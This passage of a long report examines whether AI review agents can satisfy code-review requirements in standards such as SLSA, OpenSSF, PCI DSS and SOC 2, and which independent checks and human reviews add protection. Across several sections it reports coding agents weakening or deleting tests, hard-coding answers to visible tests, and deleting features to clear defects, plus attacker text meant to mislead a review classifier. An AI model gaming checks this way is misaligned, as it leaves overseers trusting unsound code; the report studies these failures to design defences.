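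The platform reports the level in an *attestation*, a signed, machine-readable statement about how software was produced or reviewed. The framework's maker could check the cache package's attestation and reject any version below the level it requires.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change needs two such people, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. If Ben approves a change that his colleague Anna uploaded, the team meets the rule. If an agent uploads the change from its own account, a second trusted person has to review it as well as Ben. If Claude writes the change and Copilot approves it, no trusted person has agreed to it.

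The one exception is that an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule, for example by letting it merge changes without review by two people. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code on their own.

That condition works well for a simple bot, because its code determines what it does. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, so one programmer can change what it does without editing its code. A company could argue that its agent still qualifies, but the exemption would only excuse the agent's changes from review by two people, without letting the agent count as one of the two.

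An older SLSA draft defined a trusted robot as automation that an organisation could authorise to "propose and/or approve changes". The current definition doesn't mention approval.

Users who want to check for two-person review automatically may have a smaller problem, because SLSA's list of the source levels that an attestation may report ends at Level 3. The omission of Level 4 is probably an oversight, since that is the level that requires the review.

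Level 4 shows that two authorised people accepted the change, but it also doesn't show that either of them read it carefully enough to notice a wrong unit. SLSA lists reviewers who approve without reviewing, reviewers who fall for a deceptive change, and colleagues who collude among the threats that its standards do not currently address.

### How OpenSSF treats agents

OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a list of security requirements for open-source projects, requires at least one human other than the author to approve each change before it merges. This requirement, which an agent's approval can't meet, applies at the Baseline's highest level, for code projects with a large number of consistent users. OpenSSF published this version on 28 August 2026, four days before GitHub let Copilot approve pull requests.

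The word "human" is a recent addition. A February 2025 release candidate of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2025) required only a "non-author approval", so a project could have argued that Copilot's approval of a change by Claude met the requirement.

A project can fail the new requirement without its maintainers noticing. OpenSSF recommends configuring the repository to require approval from at least one other collaborator on each pull request. On GitHub, a project that requires only one approval would no longer meet the requirement once an administrator let Copilot give that approval.

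The requirement for a second person's approval also doesn't apply to smaller projects. OpenSSF's middle level, for projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, requires automated tests but not that approval. A package with few direct users can still reach thousands of shops if one of those users is a popular framework.

OpenSSF also runs Scorecard, a tool that rates open-source projects from 0 to 10 on security practices. According to OpenSSF, its weekly scan covers the million most critical projects, judged by how many others depend on them directly. One of its checks, Code-Review, looks at about 30 recent commits to see whether someone reviewed them.

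In documentation from May 2024, OpenSSF says that reviews by bots, including AI-powered ones, "do not count as code review" because they provide no assurance that a second person understands the change, which matters if the author suddenly becomes unavailable. This objection would still apply to a bot that found more defects. OpenSSF does allow that a bot's analysis may count, at least in part, toward a separate check for automated security analysis.

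The scoring rules can give strange results when agents write the code. A project loses 3 points if any change by a bot lacks a review. It loses 7 points for one unreviewed change by a human and all 10 for several. If the recent changes all come from bots, the tool gives no score.

Suppose Claude wrote ten of the cache package's last 30 commits and only Copilot reviewed them, while people wrote and reviewed the rest. If Claude used a bot account, Scorecard would give the package a 7. But if Claude worked through a programmer's account, as agents often do, Scorecard would count the same code with the same reviews as ten unreviewed human changes and give the package a 0.

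Scorecard can also overcount reviews, because it treats a change as reviewed if the account that merged it differs from the account that committed it. A programmer who asks an agent for a change and merges it unread could therefore count as its reviewer. OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics that err in both directions, and warns that the total score does not show whether a project follows any particular practice. A user who cares about human review needs to look at the result of the code review check and, ideally, at a few of the pull requests.

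### When the rules leave the reviewer open

Companies that sell software or online services often answer to other standards, whose wording leaves more room for agents.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data, requires code review for custom software. The review may be manual, automated or both, according to the copy published by WithPCI. If it is manual, someone who knows about secure coding and did not write the code must do the review, and management must give approval before release, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*.

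The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can be a person with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the code's author nor its reviewer. A manual review therefore involves at least three people. These conditions don't apply to a fully automated review, so a company might face fewer requirements if it replaced its human reviewers with an agent.

It is debatable whether an agent's review is automated in the intended sense. In the standard, "automated" was probably meant to describe scanners that search for known kinds of vulnerability. A review agent is also a program, but it reads the change and gives a verdict as a human reviewer would. If it counts as an automated process, the conditions for manual review don't apply to it. If it counts as a substitute for the manual reviewer, those conditions apply, and it fails them because it isn't an individual.

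The phrase "originating code author" is just as hard to apply. If Anna asks Claude for a change, either of them could count as the author. If Claude is the author, Anna could review the change herself, which is the same loophole GitHub closes for its own agent.

PCI DSS also has a "Customized Approach", under which a company can meet a requirement's objective in its own way. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, argues in *From Gatekeepers to Guardrails* that a company can use this approach to show that an automated control is at least as secure as manual review.

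The objective for manual review is that nobody can bypass the manual process and that it is effective at finding vulnerabilities. A company without a manual process would have trouble meeting that objective. The objective for code review in general is more flexible because it requires only that attackers be unable to exploit coding vulnerabilities in the custom software. An agent's approval could help meet this objective, but the company would need evidence of how many vulnerabilities the agent misses.

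SOC 2 is a type of audit report that service companies show to their customers, and its criterion CC8.1 covers changes to software. AuditFront's *SOC 2 CC8.1* quotes the criterion, which requires "the entity" to authorise, document, test and approve changes, among other steps. The entity is the company, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify who must approve changes on its behalf.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own description of its process, so much depends on that description. If the company has committed to having a second engineer approve every change, each merge on an agent's approval alone breaks that commitment. If the description lets an agent approve low-risk changes under a written policy, the auditor has to judge whether that arrangement is adequate.

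Some companies are unsure what an auditor would accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other customers of Vanta, which sells compliance software, whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for certain changes. RK also asked whether the AI's verdict could be the official approval, and how to stop Vanta's automatic tests from reporting such merges as failures.

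Many software suppliers follow recommendations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) lists version 1.1 as final. A draft of the next version, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), was open for public comment until 30 January 2026.

NIST's framework doesn't appear to have a specific counterpart to OpenSSF's requirement for human approval. OpenSSF lists related rules from other standards next to each of its own, though it warns that the matches may be imperfect. For human approval, it lists PCI DSS and Scorecard but not NIST's framework, which it cites for many other requirements, such as automated tests. NIST has also published a supplement on AI, but it covers the development of AI models, not the use of agents to approve code.

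| Standard | Whose approval or review it requires | Is an agent's approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA source requirements, Level 4 | Two authorised people | No |
| OpenSSF Baseline, highest level | One human other than the author | No |
| Scorecard, Code-Review check | A human | No, though it may help with another check |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | For manual reviews, a qualified person other than the author, plus management; automated reviews are also allowed | Disputed |
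| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | The company, without naming a person | Depends on the company's stated process and its auditor |
| NIST's framework, version 1.1 | No specific counterpart to OpenSSF's human approval, judging by OpenSSF's list | Apparently left open |

### One person behind two accounts

An agent's approval is weakest as protection against an untrustworthy author. Suppose Anna asks Claude to change the cache package. Claude opens the pull request from its own account, and a review agent approves it from another. The platform's records show two identities, neither of them Anna's. If she also controls the review agent, she alone decided that the change should merge.

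She may control the review agent in several ways. If it runs on her computer, she may be able to alter the script that starts it. At airCloset, for example, review agents run on the assigned reviewers' computers. If she has the password or access key for the agent's account, she can approve anything in its name. She may also be allowed to edit its instructions on what to accept.

With a service such as Copilot, Anna doesn't control the reviewer's account, so her change still has to pass the review, but no second person has to agree to it. The same is true for someone who steals Anna's account.

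The smallest number of people who could together have caused every step the rules require is therefore a better measure than the number of accounts. To find it, one lists everyone who could have caused each step alone, making a separate list for each step, and then looks for the smallest group that includes at least one person from every list.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People needed |
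|---|---|---:|
| Anna | Ben | 2 |
| Claude, at Anna's request | Anna | 1 |
| Claude, at Anna's request | A review agent that Anna controls | 1 |
| Claude, at Anna's request | Copilot, which Anna does not control | 1, if the change passes its review |
| Claude, at Anna's request | Ben | 2 |

Using a review agent from another vendor doesn't raise the number. The other vendor's model may notice different mistakes, but Anna is still the only person involved if she can start or instruct both agents. The table also leaves out the vendors and the administrators. If one vendor supplies both agents, an intruder at that vendor might be able to influence both. An administrator who can switch off the approval rule doesn't need an accomplice in any of the five cases.

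The difference between one person and two can be large. Suppose 50 people can propose changes to the package, and each has a 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

To find the chance that at least two do, one also subtracts the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.005 × 0.995⁴⁹ ≈ 2.6%

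In this example, a thief who needs one account is more than eight times as likely to succeed as one who needs two. The figures are only an illustration, and two-person review is weaker than they suggest. Thefts are not independent, because the same campaign may target the whole team, and a thief with one account might persuade an honest colleague to approve a harmful change. But the thief still has to deceive that colleague, who may ask Anna about the change in person.

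SLSA's threat list, which is still a working draft, recognises this problem. It describes a common way around review, in which one person controls both their own account and a bot's. It advises software producers to track everyone who has permission to review and can also control a privileged bot. A common solution is to stop bots from contributing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviewers when they do. SLSA recommends that two people, not counting the bot, review changes that a bot writes.

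Companies that want to keep agent approval could at least separate control of the two agents. People who request changes from the author agent would have no access to the review agent's account, instructions or approval settings, and someone else would have to approve any change to these. This would stop Anna from rigging the review, though she could still merge whatever the review agent accepts.

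### Does compliance require manual review?

Vercel, whose agent now approves most pull requests in its largest repository, argues that companies can comply with the usual standards without manual review if they authorise, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process that an auditor can check. Its head of governance, risk and compliance, Kacee Taylor, helped design the system, and Vercel says the company remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout.

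The argument fits the wording of CC8.1 well, which requires approval but doesn't specify that a person must give it. It partly fits PCI DSS, which permits automated reviews but leaves unclear whether an agent's verdict counts as one. It doesn't fit the highest levels of SLSA or the OpenSSF Baseline, both of which require human reviewers. Those two are voluntary, and the Baseline is meant for open-source projects, so a company such as Vercel can pass its audit without meeting them. But it can't claim two-person review for changes that only its agent approved.

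The statement about SOC 2 also comes from Vercel itself. It doesn't quote an auditor's assessment of the new process, so other companies can't be sure their auditors would agree.

Vercel argues that the agent has improved compliance because the classifier gives written reasons, replacing approvals that left no record beyond a click. Vercel also checks the classifier's accuracy and the rates of reverts and rollbacks every week.

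The agent's approval record helps an auditor see why the agent let each change through. For users, the record is less informative than it looks, because it shows only why a change seemed low-risk, not whether anyone searched it for defects. A human approval without comments doesn't show that either, but it identifies a second person who accepted the change and whom the company can question later.

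The argument is weaker when the threat is a dishonest employee or an account thief. The ban on automatic approval for first-time contributors doesn't stop someone who steals an established programmer's account. If the classifier labels the thief's change low-risk, nobody else has to approve it.

Vercel hardened the classifier against text that attackers might write to mislead it, citing the GlassWorm campaign, which involved more than 150 repositories. It also gave the model no tools, so the only possible outcomes are an approval or a warning. Vercel says the worst a successful attack could achieve is the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request.

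That understates the risk, because the attacker would be trying to get a low-risk label for a change that doesn't deserve one. The worst case is that a high-risk change gets approved, unless one of Vercel's fixed rules sends it to a person.

SLSA advises against exceptions to review, even for documentation, because someone could make a harmful change fit the exception. The same objection applies to any system that lets low-risk changes skip human review, including Copilot's option to approve only certain file paths. But removing every exception would bring back the delays that led Vercel to introduce its system. A company may reasonably accept the risk of exceptions for its own website, but the maker of a package accepts it for thousands of users, most of whom don't know there was a choice.

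### Telling users who approved the change

The cache team could require an agent's approval for every change and still honestly claim SLSA Level 3, as long as it met the other conditions. Level 3 requires an organisation to enforce its chosen rules continuously and document what they mean, but it doesn't require those rules to include human review.

The team could also say so in the attestation. SLSA lets organisations add their own labels, so the team could define one for changes that only an agent approved and another for changes that a person also approved. The framework's maker might then accept agent approval for a cache but require a person's approval for payment code. SLSA leaves the meaning of these labels to each organisation, so the framework's maker would have to read every supplier's definitions before relying on them.

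## Which checks do not depend on a review agent's opinion?

A check is independent of the author agent if it uses evidence the agent did not produce and the agent cannot change the check. An agent's own tests are not independent, because if the agent misreads a requirement, it will probably write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, and the test will pass. Tests that people wrote earlier are better evidence, but only if the agent cannot edit them.

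Independence doesn't make a check thorough. A locked test that requests a product would still miss the wrong unit in the product cache.

| Check | Where the evidence comes from | What the author agent must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Specification written beforehand | People who know what the software should do | The specification and the tests based on it |
| Hidden tests | Cases the agent has not seen | The tests, which it must not be able to read either |
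| Static analysis | General rules about dangerous code | The rules and the list of exceptions |
| Dependency and secret scanning | Records of packages and known vulnerabilities; typical formats of passwords and keys | The list of permitted packages and exceptions |
| Staged release with rollback | The software's behaviour with real users | The alarms and the size of each stage |

### Tests the agent can edit

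When a change fails a test, an agent can correct the change or weaken the test. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents remove tests or skip steps in the pipeline. It advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the pipeline unless the author can justify it, and to look for tests that are missing or no longer run and for cuts to the required *coverage*, the share of code that the tests execute.

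Agents don't necessarily modify or delete existing tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests with agent involvement and 3,122 without. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, those with agent involvement more often added tests, while the human ones more often modified or deleted existing tests. Deleting a test can be right, for instance when a feature is removed, so a team might have a person review deletions instead of forbidding them.

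A more common problem is that no test runs the new code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured this for merged changes by coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. The agents' changes to tests raised coverage in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests that included them. Error handling was especially likely to go untested, which would matter to a payment service when a bank fails to respond.

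GitHub's guide suggests requiring a new test that fails on the old code. The pipeline can verify this by running the agent's test on both the old and new code. A test that passes on both does not show that the change fixed anything. Even a test that fails before the change and passes after it can reflect the agent's misunderstanding of what the code should do.

### What does a passing test suite prove?

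SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the Django experiment, accepts an agent's change if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for the benchmark's 500 tasks and ran them on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests. The changes came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025.

A language model first wrote tests for code related to the official fix, including lines that no existing test had run. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 changes (19.8%).

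One task required a program to pass on a database password as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 changes passed even though they did not convert other kinds of value to text. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected changes by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Some of the stronger tests could at first reject valid fixes, a problem OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also describes in tests taken from pull requests. Yu and colleagues found and corrected such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15%, but the doubt Shen and colleagues raised about the remaining Django tests still applies.

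Even stronger tests would not settle whether a change is good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so this figure is not an error rate.

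A company can't apply SWE-ABS to a new change, because the method needs a correct fix to start from. But it can deliberately add faults to working code and count how many the tests catch. This technique, called *mutation testing*, shows where a passing result means little.

### Tests the agent cannot see

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write code that works only for the test cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a specification and visible tests of individual features. The hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a hidden test might check both in one query.

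The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised the repeated attempts. One agent's "compiler" just stored the answers to the visible tests. Further attempts did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, so telling an agent to continue until the tests pass is not enough.

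Zhao et al. call this gap *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a measure without achieving its purpose. But the hidden tests were also harder, so an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would show a gap too. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to merge, because the code fails in both cases.

Hidden tests detect code that works only on the known examples, but they miss any case their authors didn't think of. They also stop being hidden if the pipeline shows the agent each failed test in full. It is safer to report only which requirement the change violated and to limit the number of attempts.

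### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, a security software company, went furthest in replacing code review with tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. At first, the team's agents took shortcuts to pass narrow tests. The team then wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase.

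StrongDM's AI team built imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services its software works with so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Coding agents wrote these imitations too, according to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026). If an agent misunderstood how Slack works, the imitation and the product could contain the same mistake. The team reduced this risk by aiming to make the imitations fully compatible with widely used public software for connecting to the real services. Its agents did not write that software, so it provides separate evidence of how the services work.

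StrongDM measures what it calls *satisfaction*, the share of test runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction score, defect rate or comparison with reviewed code, so his account shows that a team can work without code review but not how reliable the resulting software is. A language model judges the runs, so the method still depends on a model's opinion, but about what the software does rather than how the code looks.

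### Specifications and who writes them

Zietsman recommends *executable specifications* as an independent reference for the code. These are examples of required behaviour that the pipeline runs as tests. In his experiments, they caught all 15 planted bugs, including the wrong order of diagnosis codes that all four AI reviewers had missed. But the examples targeted the bugs exactly, because whoever planted the bugs knew where they were. The experiments therefore show that the right example catches a bug, but they don't show that a team would have thought to write it.

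A team could easily choose an example that misses the cache's fault. Suppose the specification requires a renamed product to appear under its new name within 60 seconds. The faulty cache passes because it discards the old name after 60 milliseconds. A second example, requiring two requests 30 seconds apart to cause only one database query, would reveal the mistake.

A specification can also be wrong, and Zietsman acknowledges that the pipeline then confirms the wrong behaviour. To find such errors, he recommends user testing and observing how people use the software.

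An agent may also write the specification. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a language model produced executable examples in under five minutes. Practitioners estimated that this often saved a day's work per feature. If the author agent writes both the examples and the code, one misunderstanding can affect both. A person who knows the requirement should therefore approve the examples before the agent starts coding, and the agent should not be able to edit them afterwards. Reading a few examples is quicker than reading all the code.

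### What scanners find

Static analysis examines code without running it. It works well for mistakes that look alike in every program, such as inserting a user's text directly into a database command. When *SWE-chat* (2026) applied Semgrep to agents' code, a third of the vulnerabilities it flagged involved pipeline components whose versions could change without notice. Semgrep also flagged unsafe handling of file paths and database commands.

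Missing permission checks are much harder to find, because each application has its own rules about who may see what. A page that returns any invoice by number is correct if all users share their invoices, but has a serious flaw if they don't. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 known flaws of this kind in real web applications. Neither tool found any of them, though Semgrep produced 6,398 other findings. The test may understate what the tools can find, since developers may already have fixed the flaws that scanners detect. Still, a clean scan is very weak evidence that an application's permission checks are in place.

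Teams can catch more defects by checking code against their own project rules. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, most of them violations of project rules. Nine free analysis tools found 8, while CodeAssure, a commercial checker, found all 31. When the largest model received the locations of the violations from CodeAssure, the share of successful repairs rose from 45% to 93%. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so an independent test would be valuable.

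Agents in her experiment also often removed a defect by deleting the new file and the feature in it, a problem that affects any checker. The largest model did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. CodeAssure normally warns agents about such deletions. When Wynter turned that warning off, the medium-sized model's deletions rose from 2 to 29 of 125 runs. A scan that finds nothing therefore needs a second check that the feature still exists and works.

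Dependency scanning checks the outside packages a change adds. GitHub's coding agent compares new packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security. This catches published flaws but misses any that nobody has reported.

Agents also recommend packages that don't exist, and checking whether a package exists isn't enough. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 recommendations by coding models as invented. Half of the names did not exist in Python's public package index. The other half existed but had descriptions that looked suspicious, and at least one of these belonged to a genuine project. Checking names against a list of packages the company has already approved avoids guessing.

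Secret scanning searches the code for passwords and access keys. It recognises keys with a typical format but can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. If it finds a key only after the agent has pushed the code, the team should replace the key, because deleting the line leaves a copy in the history.

### Releasing a change in stages

Some faults, such as those that depend on timing or a partly failed network, appear only when real customers use the software. In a *staged release*, a small share of customers receives the new version first. If errors increase, the pipeline *rolls back* to the previous version.

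Help Net Security reports that New Relic found AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in production as engineers' peer-reviewed code. New Relic sells monitoring software, but the comparison suggests that the production stage deserves attention.

The first stage of a release has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a service handles 500,000 payments a day and releases a change to 1% of its customers, the new version will process about 5,000 payments on the first day. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000, independently of the others, then has only a 39% chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, the new version would need to process about 30,000 payments, which would take six days at that stage.

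Monitoring may also register a page as healthy when it shows one customer's data to another. A rollback can't recover leaked data or money that has already gone to the wrong account.

### A merge policy for a payment service

Kestrel Pay, a fictional company, has an author agent write changes and two review agents examine each one. The policy below combines the checks so that a review agent's approval is enough only for changes where a mistake would do little damage.

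1. **Separate credentials.** The author agent can push to its own branches and open pull requests, but it cannot approve, merge or change settings. The review agents cannot push code. People who give the author agent tasks do not control the review agents.
2. **Protected files.** A person must approve any change to existing tests, the pipeline, scanner settings, dependencies, specifications or the policy itself. The author agent may add tests. Hidden tests sit in a repository that none of the agents can read, so a review comment cannot reveal them.
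3. **Permitted paths.** Agents' approvals are enough only for stylesheets, images and help pages. Anything not on this list needs a person, including folders that someone creates later.
4. **Limited size.** A change of more than 200 lines or five files goes to a person, as does any deletion of a file.
5. **Fresh approval.** Every new commit cancels all approvals and restarts all checks.
6. **Limited revisions.** After two rejected versions, a person takes over.
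7. **Escalation.** If one review agent approves and the other objects, a person decides. The same applies if an agent approves a change but describes a defect in it. The author agent cannot dismiss an objection.
8. **Staged release.** New versions go to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. The agents cannot change the alarms that trigger a rollback.

The numbers are judgements that Kestrel Pay should adjust to its own results. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if a change touches more than five unrelated files. In SpecBench, larger programs had larger gaps between visible and hidden test results, but even the smallest program had about 1,500 lines, so the study can't justify a 200-line limit.

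Suppose the author agent edits 18 lines of a stylesheet to enlarge the "Pay" button on phones. On small screens, the new button covers the transaction fee, so an existing test that checks whether customers can see the fee fails. The agent moves the button and pushes a new commit. The tests pass, both review agents approve, and the change merges without a person reading it. Customers complete payments at the usual rate during the first stage of the release, so the release continues. If the agent had edited the test instead of moving the button, the change would have gone to a person.

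Kestrel Pay wants to let customers see which devices are logged in to their account and log any of them out. A product manager and a security engineer approve a specification, and the agent writes 160 lines of code. The login code is not on the list of permitted paths, so a person must approve the change whatever the review agents decide.

The new page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the devices belong to that visitor. The scanners report nothing, and the existing tests pass. A hidden test then logs in as one customer and requests another customer's devices, which the page wrongly displays. The pipeline sends the author agent only the requirement that customers must not see each other's devices, and the agent adds the missing check.

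One review agent approves the second version. The other objects that a device can keep using the account for up to an hour after the customer logs it out. The specification doesn't set a time limit for ending access, so the disagreement goes to the security engineer. She decides that access must end immediately, adds this to the specification and writes another hidden test. The coding agent's next commit cancels the earlier approval, and all the checks run again before she reviews the final version.

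Kestrel Pay releases the page to its own staff before the first 1% of customers. If the original version had reached customers, they could have seen strangers' devices, probably without triggering any alarms, so the hidden test matters far more for this change than the ability to roll back.

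## When does human sign-off add protection?

Kestrel Pay's policy sends a change to a person whenever it touches sensitive code or the review agents disagree. This review helps only if the person can find problems the agents missed and is willing to stop the merge. Software developers disagree about how often human reviewers manage both with agents' code and whether routine changes are worth their time.

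### The case for a person behind every change

When a person has to understand every change before it is merged, at least one colleague will have understood it. If payments start failing at night, that colleague can help find the cause and later explain why the team accepted the change. Without this requirement, a team can build up what *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls "understanding and ownership debt", meaning code that seems to work but that nobody can explain or feels responsible for. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure whether agents' code creates more of it.

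People also know things that nobody has written down. All four AI reviewers in Zietsman's experiment failed to notice that the diagnosis codes were in the wrong order, but someone who works with those codes every day might have.

The Linux distribution Debian and OWASP, a software security non-profit, have guidelines that require human review of every pull request, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). Individual projects are often less strict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required some human involvement, which can mean less than a review by a second person.

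### The case against routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of agents' code is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error, and a person reading them will struggle to find it. The reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and a real examination would take too long. Vercel's reviewers fit this description, having approved over half of all changes without a comment before the company's experiment.

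The time that human review takes, by contrast, is easy to see. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. If agents write more code and the number of reviewers stays the same, either the review queue grows or each change gets less attention. He also cites researchers at Microsoft who concluded in 2015 that code reviews rarely find deep errors in logic.

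Monperrus would have independent agents review each change and combine their verdicts with tests and security scans. People would read a summary of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents' verdicts were uncertain, when a change was risky or architecturally new, or when the law required a named person to answer for it. Companies already let tests and scanners block a release without naming someone responsible for every verdict, and he thinks this can work for agents too. He concedes that teams would lose some of the conversations that help programmers learn from each other, and would have to replace them with mentoring or pair programming.

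Monperrus's criticism of human review is stronger than his case for agents. Much of that case rests on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents fix problems. Finding the mistake in someone else's fix is a different task, and in the Django experiment even the best configuration approved 45% of the wrong changes. Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as research that still needs doing, and accepts that until then claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". Even if people missed more defects than agents, they might still catch some that agents miss.

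Both sides want a person to review the riskiest changes but disagree about routine ones, so it matters a lot who decides which changes are routine.

### Do reviewers treat agents' code differently?

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly four in five of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

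| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it anyway and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
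| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests when an AI had written the change (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), but less likely to accept those tests as sufficient reason to approve, which makes sense if the author agent may also have written the tests. Respondents did not use more methods of checking overall, but they relied less on the author's explanation and more on running the code and looking at the surrounding files.

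*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to draw on the same survey, since the number of respondents and their countries match exactly, so it doesn't independently confirm these results. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents were to accept different kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For *refactoring*, which restructures code without changing what it does, the share likely to accept was 52.3% for human-written changes and 19.7% for AI-written ones. For login and security code, the shares were 8.4% and 5.4%, a smaller gap because few respondents would accept either kind on those terms.

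Since AI-written pull requests became common, 77.8% of survey respondents had seen an increase in pull requests needing review. If the submitter hasn't worked out what the code is for or whether it fits the project, the reviewer has to. A vague AI-generated description made 64.9% of respondents more likely to postpone or skip a review, by their own account.

These results are self-reported, and reviewers may describe themselves as stricter than they are. The questions about willingness to accept a change always presented the human-written version first, and only the AI version mentioned an additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences in willingness as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

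### What happens when the queue is long?

Newman and colleagues found that many reviewers fall short of their own standards. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, one of whom said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." In July and August 2026 they surveyed 2,590 other developers at a large software company. Since AI-assisted programming arrived, 47% said, they had more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. About 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and roughly a quarter said they dealt that often with authors who could not explain or justify a change.

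The response rate was 9%, and developers who struggle with reviews may have been more likely to answer. But the two surveys are easy to reconcile, because a reviewer can sincerely intend to block every uncertain change and still approve some when busy.

Most developers who used AI to help with reviews said that it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't use it. They may have started using AI because they had more to review. The result fits Monperrus's claim that an agent's review brings little relief as long as a person must still review everything.

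*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the GitHub projects studied, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. That is far below the 84% Duma and colleagues reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Duma's team included unmerged pull requests and did not count silent approvals as reviews.

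However, in 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### Do reviewers overlook duplicated code?

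Reviewers may also miss problems that don't affect whether the code works. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. In one project, with 617 pull requests, it measured how often new code repeated existing code. A model represented each function as a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things got similar lists even if their wording differed. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any existing function, excluding functions the author only moved or renamed.

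Agents' pull requests scored 0.287 on average and people's scored 0.153. Duplicated code is hard to maintain because a programmer who corrects one copy may not know about the other. Suppose an agent writes a second caching function for the product catalogue instead of using the existing one. Someone may later correct the time unit in one function while the other still discards records after 60 milliseconds.

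Huang and colleagues also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's, and the researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. The data don't support this very well, because a polite comment can still point out a duplicate and reviewers have little reason to get angry with a machine. The researchers also measured duplication in one project but emotions across all of them, and didn't check whether reviewers had objected to the duplicated functions.

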